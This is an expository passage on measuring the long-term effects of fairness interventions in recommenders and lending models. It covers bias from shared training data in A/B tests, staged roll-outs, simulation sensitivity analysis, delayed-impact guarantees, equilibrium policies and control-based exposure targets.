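Suppose a video service tests a ranking that gives unfamiliar videos more exposure. People would watch an average of 60 minutes a day if everyone had the old ranking and 66 if everyone had the new one, so the full effect is 6 minutes. Viewing would rise because the recommender would learn which unfamiliar videos are good and creators would make more of them. During the test, both versions train on everyone's data, so users of the old ranking benefit too. If ρ is the share of users given the new ranking, suppose they watch 61 + 5ρ minutes and users of the old one watch 60 + 4ρ.

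| Share of users with new ranking | Minutes, new ranking | Minutes, old ranking | Measured effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.5 | 60.4 | 1.1 | −4.9 |
| 50% | 63.5 | 62.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| 90% | 65.5 | 63.6 | 1.9 | −4.1 |

In the 10% test, the new ranking does 4.5 minutes worse than it would alone and the old one does 0.4 minutes better, which gives the bias of −4.9 minutes.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, expect small tests to favour the old version in most cases. A few test users can't make a niche game popular, or fill a multiplayer game that needs many people online at once. Creators have little reason to adapt to a ranking that hardly anyone sees, and their pay may still depend on the old one.

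A small test can also overstate a rule's benefit. Few applicants would learn to game a lending rule that applies to 5% of them, so the test could show an improvement that disappears after launch.

Zheng and Zhao report two examples from live systems, neither of them a fairness intervention. In one, a platform introduced a new thumbnail format to different groups of users in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but later analyses found a benefit both times. They suggest that creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and that the recommender may have given more exposure to content that looked good in it. In the other, changes to what a ranking algorithm optimises produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and did not test their explanations, so these cases are only early evidence.

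### Separate data, staged roll-outs and longer tests

The most direct remedy for bias from shared data is to train each version only on data from its own users. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, simulated this design and two others, one that assigns whole clusters of users to the same version and one that divides the content as well as the users. All three reduced the bias, and a large test on a global recommender confirmed that it occurs in practice.

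With separation, however, a version with 5% of the users gets only 5% of the data, and may perform badly for that reason alone. Equal groups solve this problem but expose half of all users to an unproven change, and running two complete training systems is expensive. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes full separation as often infeasible. Separation also doesn't reproduce the response of creators, because they still see a platform with two rankings.

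*BAFF* (2026) measures interference between models on a live advertising platform. One model first serves all traffic for two days, to produce training data that no other model has influenced. Two models then run together for two days, and for the last three days the platform divides its traffic equally among five versions. Longer periods would give better measurements, but the researchers kept them short to limit the business risk. The whole test lasts a week, which is too short to observe people changing their habits or qualifications.

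A staged roll-out takes fewer resources. The operator gives the new version to a growing share of users, usually with a phase at 50%, and checks whether the measured effect grows. In the video example, the effect grows only from 1.1 to 1.5 minutes because the old ranking also benefits from the shared data. The rise from 60.4 to 62.0 minutes among users of the old ranking is a better clue, although a holiday or a popular new series could also cause it. Zheng and Zhao recommend checking after launch which items gained exposure, whether users' satisfaction with them changed, and whether attention became less concentrated.

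An operator can also keep a small group on the old system after launch. This allows a long comparison, but the group no longer shows what the old system would have been like on its own. In the last row of the table, the comparison shows only 1.9 of the 6 minutes. Training the old version only on its own users' data would improve the estimate, but the operator would have to maintain two systems. The people in this group would also miss any benefit of the intervention while the comparison lasted.

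How often does a longer test change the conclusion? *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects evidence from technology companies that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same direction:

- At Netflix, the decision whether to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests.
- Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.
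- At Pinterest, the effect of adding notification badges on the number of daily users fell from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive.

Reversals therefore seem uncommon in ordinary product tests. But this evidence mostly concerns business measures, and bias from shared data can distort early and late results in the same way. People interviewed for the study also said reversals are more common after changes to signals of content quality or relevance. Many of the recommender interventions described above are changes of this kind.

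### Simulating many possible futures

A simulation can cover years of retraining without exposing anyone to harm, but its designers have to assume how people respond. *FairSense*, which compared lending policies under 768 combinations of assumptions, offers a way to find out which assumptions matter. The designer lists several possible values for each uncertain quantity and each design choice. For every combination, the program runs the simulation repeatedly with different random events. It stops after m runs, when

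1.96 × standard deviation / (mean × √m) < 0.05

If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, 16 runs are enough.

The program then measures how much unfairness grew in each run. Suppose the gap between two groups is 2, 5, 9 and 4 percentage points in four successive rounds. Compared with the first round, the average gap is 3 points higher and the maximum gap is 7 points higher. A designer who wants to prevent severe unfairness at any time would use the maximum.

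Finally, a regression estimates how much each setting, and each pair of settings, contributes to the result:

y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + error

Here y is the growth in unfairness and each p is a setting. The researchers rank the settings by how much of the variation in y each one explains.

One of their case studies simulates the use of scores that predict a patient's risk of opioid addiction. Doctors prescribe less to patients with high scores, and patients who don't get enough medication may visit more doctors, which raises their scores further. The gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%. The choice between two types of machine-learning model explained 97% of the variation, so assumptions about patients' behaviour hardly mattered.

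In predictive policing, by contrast, average unfairness in how police were allocated to districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation. Unfairness grew less when police discovered more of these crimes, so sending some officers outside the hotspots may help.

These rankings depend on the values the researchers tried. The policing study used only one prediction model and always chose 50 hotspots, so its ranking could not show whether the model or the number of hotspots matters. Similarly, testing only a narrow range of some human behaviour would make that behaviour look unimportant.

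Trying every combination can also take days. *FairSense* reduces the work by choosing a small set of combinations that includes every possible pair of values at least once. For lending, 33 combinations gave a similar ranking to all 768 and took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

### How assumptions about choice affect the result

For recommenders, one of the most important assumptions is how people choose from a list. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared simulated choices with the films that 2,461 people had rated over two years. They retrained five recommenders every simulated month and tried 14 rules for choosing from a list of ten films.

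Mansoury and colleagues used a rule in which the chance of choosing the film at position k is e^(−αk). With α = 1.4, the chance is 25% for the first film and less than one in a million for the tenth. In another common rule, people pick two of the ten films at random, so every film has a 20% chance. So if a re-ranking program moves a little-known film to the end of the list, the film gains many viewers only under the random rule.

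No single rule suited everyone. The rule with α = 1.4 most often came closest to people's real mix of genres, but with one standard recommender it was the best rule for only 26% of users. Ungruh and colleagues then gave each person the rule that had suited them best with this recommender, and tested these assignments with the four other recommenders. The average match in genres improved slightly with three of them, for example from 0.873 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They used the same people's real choices to select the rules and to judge them, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

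The number of films chosen may explain much of the difference between the rules. With α = 1.4, the formula adds only about 0.3 films a month to a person's history, while people actually added two. The history therefore hardly changes and still resembles the person's real tastes. The rule that most often predicted a film the person really watched adds about 3.4 films a month, which gives it more chances both to be right and to distort the mix of genres. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures. They conclude that researchers must decide which aspect of behaviour a simulation should reproduce before trying to make it realistic.

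### What would validate a simulator

Matching past behaviour is not enough to validate a simulator, because simulators with different assumptions can fit the same data. Suppose little-known films make up 10% of the places on a service's lists and 10% of views. One simulator assumes that people choose films in proportion to how often they see them listed, and another assumes that people search for the little-known films they want. Both reproduce the 10% share of views. If the service doubles these films' exposure, the first simulator predicts a 20% share and the second predicts no change.

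To distinguish them, researchers need data from a real change in exposure, preferably a randomised one. They should fix the simulator's settings using earlier data, predict the difference between the treatment and control groups, and compare the prediction with what happened. They should make this comparison over several rounds of retraining and separately for each affected group, because opposite errors for two groups can cancel out in the average.

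*FairSense* does not test its simulations against real deployments. Like Palit and colleagues, it considers such experiments ethically questionable, as well as extremely difficult. Instead, it compares its results with earlier theoretical models of lending and policing and finds them consistent. This is weak support, because the simulations took many of their assumptions from the same research. The paper also suggests monitoring a system after deployment and correcting the simulator when people don't behave as it assumed.

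### Choosing the later outcome as the goal

A designer can also build the later outcome into the system's objective or constraints. The table compares a fixed fairness rule with three ways of doing this.

| Approach | Objective | Constraint | What the designer must know about people's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fairness rule | Present profit or accuracy | Equal rates between groups in each round | Nothing |
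| Guarantee on delayed impact | Present accuracy | A good enough later outcome for each group, with high confidence | What happened to people after past decisions |
| Policy for a chosen equilibrium | Long-run profit | Long-run fairness, and convergence to a single equilibrium | How each decision changes people's circumstances |
| Long-horizon control | Total value over many rounds, including fairness | The way users and creators respond | How exposure changes users and creators |

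A fixed rule is the easiest to apply, but a bank that follows it cannot tell whether the extra loans will raise or lower borrowers' scores. The other approaches address this, but they can fail if the designer mispredicts how people will respond.

### A guarantee on delayed impact

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm called ELF that learns from records of past decisions and their later outcomes. A bank might record each applicant's savings two years after its decision. ELF looks for the most accurate model θ that satisfies

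P(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, with g(θ) = τ − E[I | group]

I is the later outcome under the new model, τ is the lowest acceptable average of I, and δ is the accepted risk of returning a model whose average falls below τ. The bank can set a separate constraint for each group.

The records show outcomes under the old model, so ELF reweights them. Each person's outcome counts in proportion to

chance of that decision under the new model / chance under the old model

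Suppose the old model approved 20 of 100 similar applicants at random, and a new one would approve 60. Applicants had average savings of $1,200 after approval and $700 after refusal, so the old average was $800. The estimate for the new model weights each approved applicant by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each refused one by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives an average of (20 × 3 × 1,200 + 80 × 0.5 × 700)/100 = $1,000.

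If τ is $800, this estimate could exceed it by chance, so ELF selects a model with one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If δ is 10% and the test shows with 90% confidence that average savings will exceed $850, ELF returns the model. If the test supports a lower limit of only $750, ELF returns "No Solution Found", and the bank has to collect more data or keep its old model.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF with data on young people leaving foster care in the United States. The models predicted who would find a full-time job, and the constraint required later outcomes for both Black and white people to be better than under the old model. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated this constraint, while the models trained with standard fairness rules always violated it for Black people. ELF's accuracy was 83% with 1,000 records, compared with more than 90% for the other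 methods, and the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF found a solution in 91% of trials.

The later outcomes in this test were artificial, though. Weber and colleagues calculated them with a formula in which a positive prediction always helped, so the test could not include cases like a loan that harms the borrower. The standard rules were also not designed to meet ELF's constraint.

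The guarantee depends on three assumptions that may fail in practice:

- The old model must have given every decision the new one might make some chance of occurring. A bank with a strict cut-off has no records of loans below it, so it can't use ELF to evaluate a lower cut-off.
- The world must not have changed since the bank collected its data. If savings take two years to observe, the oldest decisions are at least two years old.
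- A decision must have the same effect on a person whichever model makes it. This excludes the response in Coate and Loury's model, where a more lenient rule makes some workers stop investing in qualifications.

If the last two assumptions are wrong, ELF can return a harmful model and still report high confidence in it.

### A policy for a chosen equilibrium

ELF's guarantee covers the outcome after one deployment. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, looked for a single policy that leads a population to a fair state over many rounds and keeps it there. They describe each group by its distribution over possible states, such as levels of credit score. If μₜ is this distribution and P is the table of probabilities for moving between states under a policy, then

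μₜ₊₁ = μₜP

The group is at equilibrium when its distribution over states stops changing (μ = μP). The method searches for the policy that best achieves a long-run objective, such as profit, while meeting a fairness constraint at equilibrium. A further constraint ensures that every starting distribution leads to the same equilibrium, by requiring that people can get from any state to any other and do not move through the states in a fixed cycle.

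Suppose each person has either a low or a high score. In each round, 10% of high scorers drop to a low score. A loan gives a low scorer a 40% chance of moving up in group A and a 20% chance in group B. Nobody moves up without a loan. If the bank lends to 25% of low scorers in A and 50% in B, then 10% of low scorers in each group move up per round. Equal numbers move up and down when half of each group has a high score.

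A group that starts with 20% high scorers will have 26% after one round, then 31%, and eventually 50%. If a government subsidy suddenly raises the share to 80%, the share falls back to 50% over time. Changing the equilibrium requires changing the probabilities. In one of Rateike and colleagues' simulations, advice to rejected applicants on how to qualify changed them, and the share of creditworthy applicants who got loans rose from about 81% to 94%.

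If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the equilibrium will also differ from the predicted one. If a loan gives low scorers in group B only a 10% chance of moving up, the same policy leaves B with 33% high scorers instead of 50%. A fixed policy can't correct for this, but a feedback controller like Raab and Liu's would keep adjusting. Performative DRO would instead account for a range of possible responses in advance, which would make its decisions more cautious.

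Rateike and colleagues measured how much imperfect knowledge worsens results in a simulation based on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The long-run gap in equal opportunity was supposed to be at most 1 percentage point.

| What the designer knew about responses | Gap at equilibrium | Average gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Estimates from past data | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
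| Nothing at first, then estimates from use | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Estimates from past data, updated during use | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

The policy based only on past data missed the target by a wide margin, yet its long-run benefit to the decision-maker was within 1% of the best result. An institution that monitored only its own returns would have seen almost no sign of the problem. Updating the estimates solved it here, but in practice the effect of a loan or a university place can take years to observe.

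In a separate simulation with credit scores, the long-run policy was about as fair as one that enforced equal opportunity in every round, and it varied less over time. It also earned only slightly less than a policy that only maximised profit. However, defaulting did not lower anyone's score, so the simulation left out the main harm in Liu and colleagues' lending model. The population can also go through an unfair period before it reaches the equilibrium.

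### Recommenders as control systems

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies methods from control engineering, which deals with systems such as thermostats that measure a result and adjust their behaviour. It divides the problem into meeting an exposure target and choosing the right target.

To meet a target, the recommender adds a bonus to the score of any item whose group is behind schedule:

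new score = predicted interest + γ × max(0, planned exposure so far − actual exposure so far)

Suppose a news service wants local news to receive 70,000 views in a week. After three days it should have 30,000 views but has only 24,000, a shortfall of 6 thousand. With γ = 0.05, each local article gets a bonus of 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, so one with a predicted interest of 0.5 scores 0.8 and ranks above a non-local article at 0.7. The bonus disappears when local news catches up. The service can therefore show local news mainly on days when readers want it, whereas a rule requiring equal exposure every hour would force it on them at other times. The controller needs only a count of past exposure, not a theory of how readers respond.

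Choosing the target does require such a theory. De Pasquale and colleagues write the problem as maximising

Σ γᵗU(vₜ, β(vₜ)), subject to vₜ₊₁ = f(vₜ, β(vₜ))

Here vₜ is the state of the platform, for example how active each user group is, and β is the recommendation policy. U combines usefulness and fairness, γ now sets how much later rounds count, and f describes how the platform changes in response to recommendations.

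In one example, two groups of 100 users each prefer creator 1, while a group of 10 prefers creator 2. Creator 3 interests almost nobody. Creators tend to leave if they receive less than 10% of all exposure. If everyone sees their favourite, creator 2 gets 4.8% and will almost certainly leave. The small group would then have to watch creator 1, and its members' interest in what they see would fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

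Guaranteeing every creator 12% of exposure would make creator 2 likely to stay, but it would also benefit creator 3 and reduce total interest by 16% in the current round. If the guarantee instead depended on how much interest each creator attracts, creator 2 could get 12% while creator 3 got almost nothing, and total interest would fall by only about 4%.

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance in the long run. This example supports a weaker claim. Keeping creator 2 loses about 8 units of interest per round, mostly among users in one of the large groups, and preserves 7 units for the small group. The guarantee therefore redistributes interest without increasing the total, unless members of the small group would otherwise leave the platform.

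The result also depends on the assumed 10% threshold. If creators need 15% of exposure to stay, a guarantee of 12% requires the same sacrifice but leaves creator 2 with only a 5% chance of staying. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that validated models of such responses are scarce and that the data needed to build them are hard to get.
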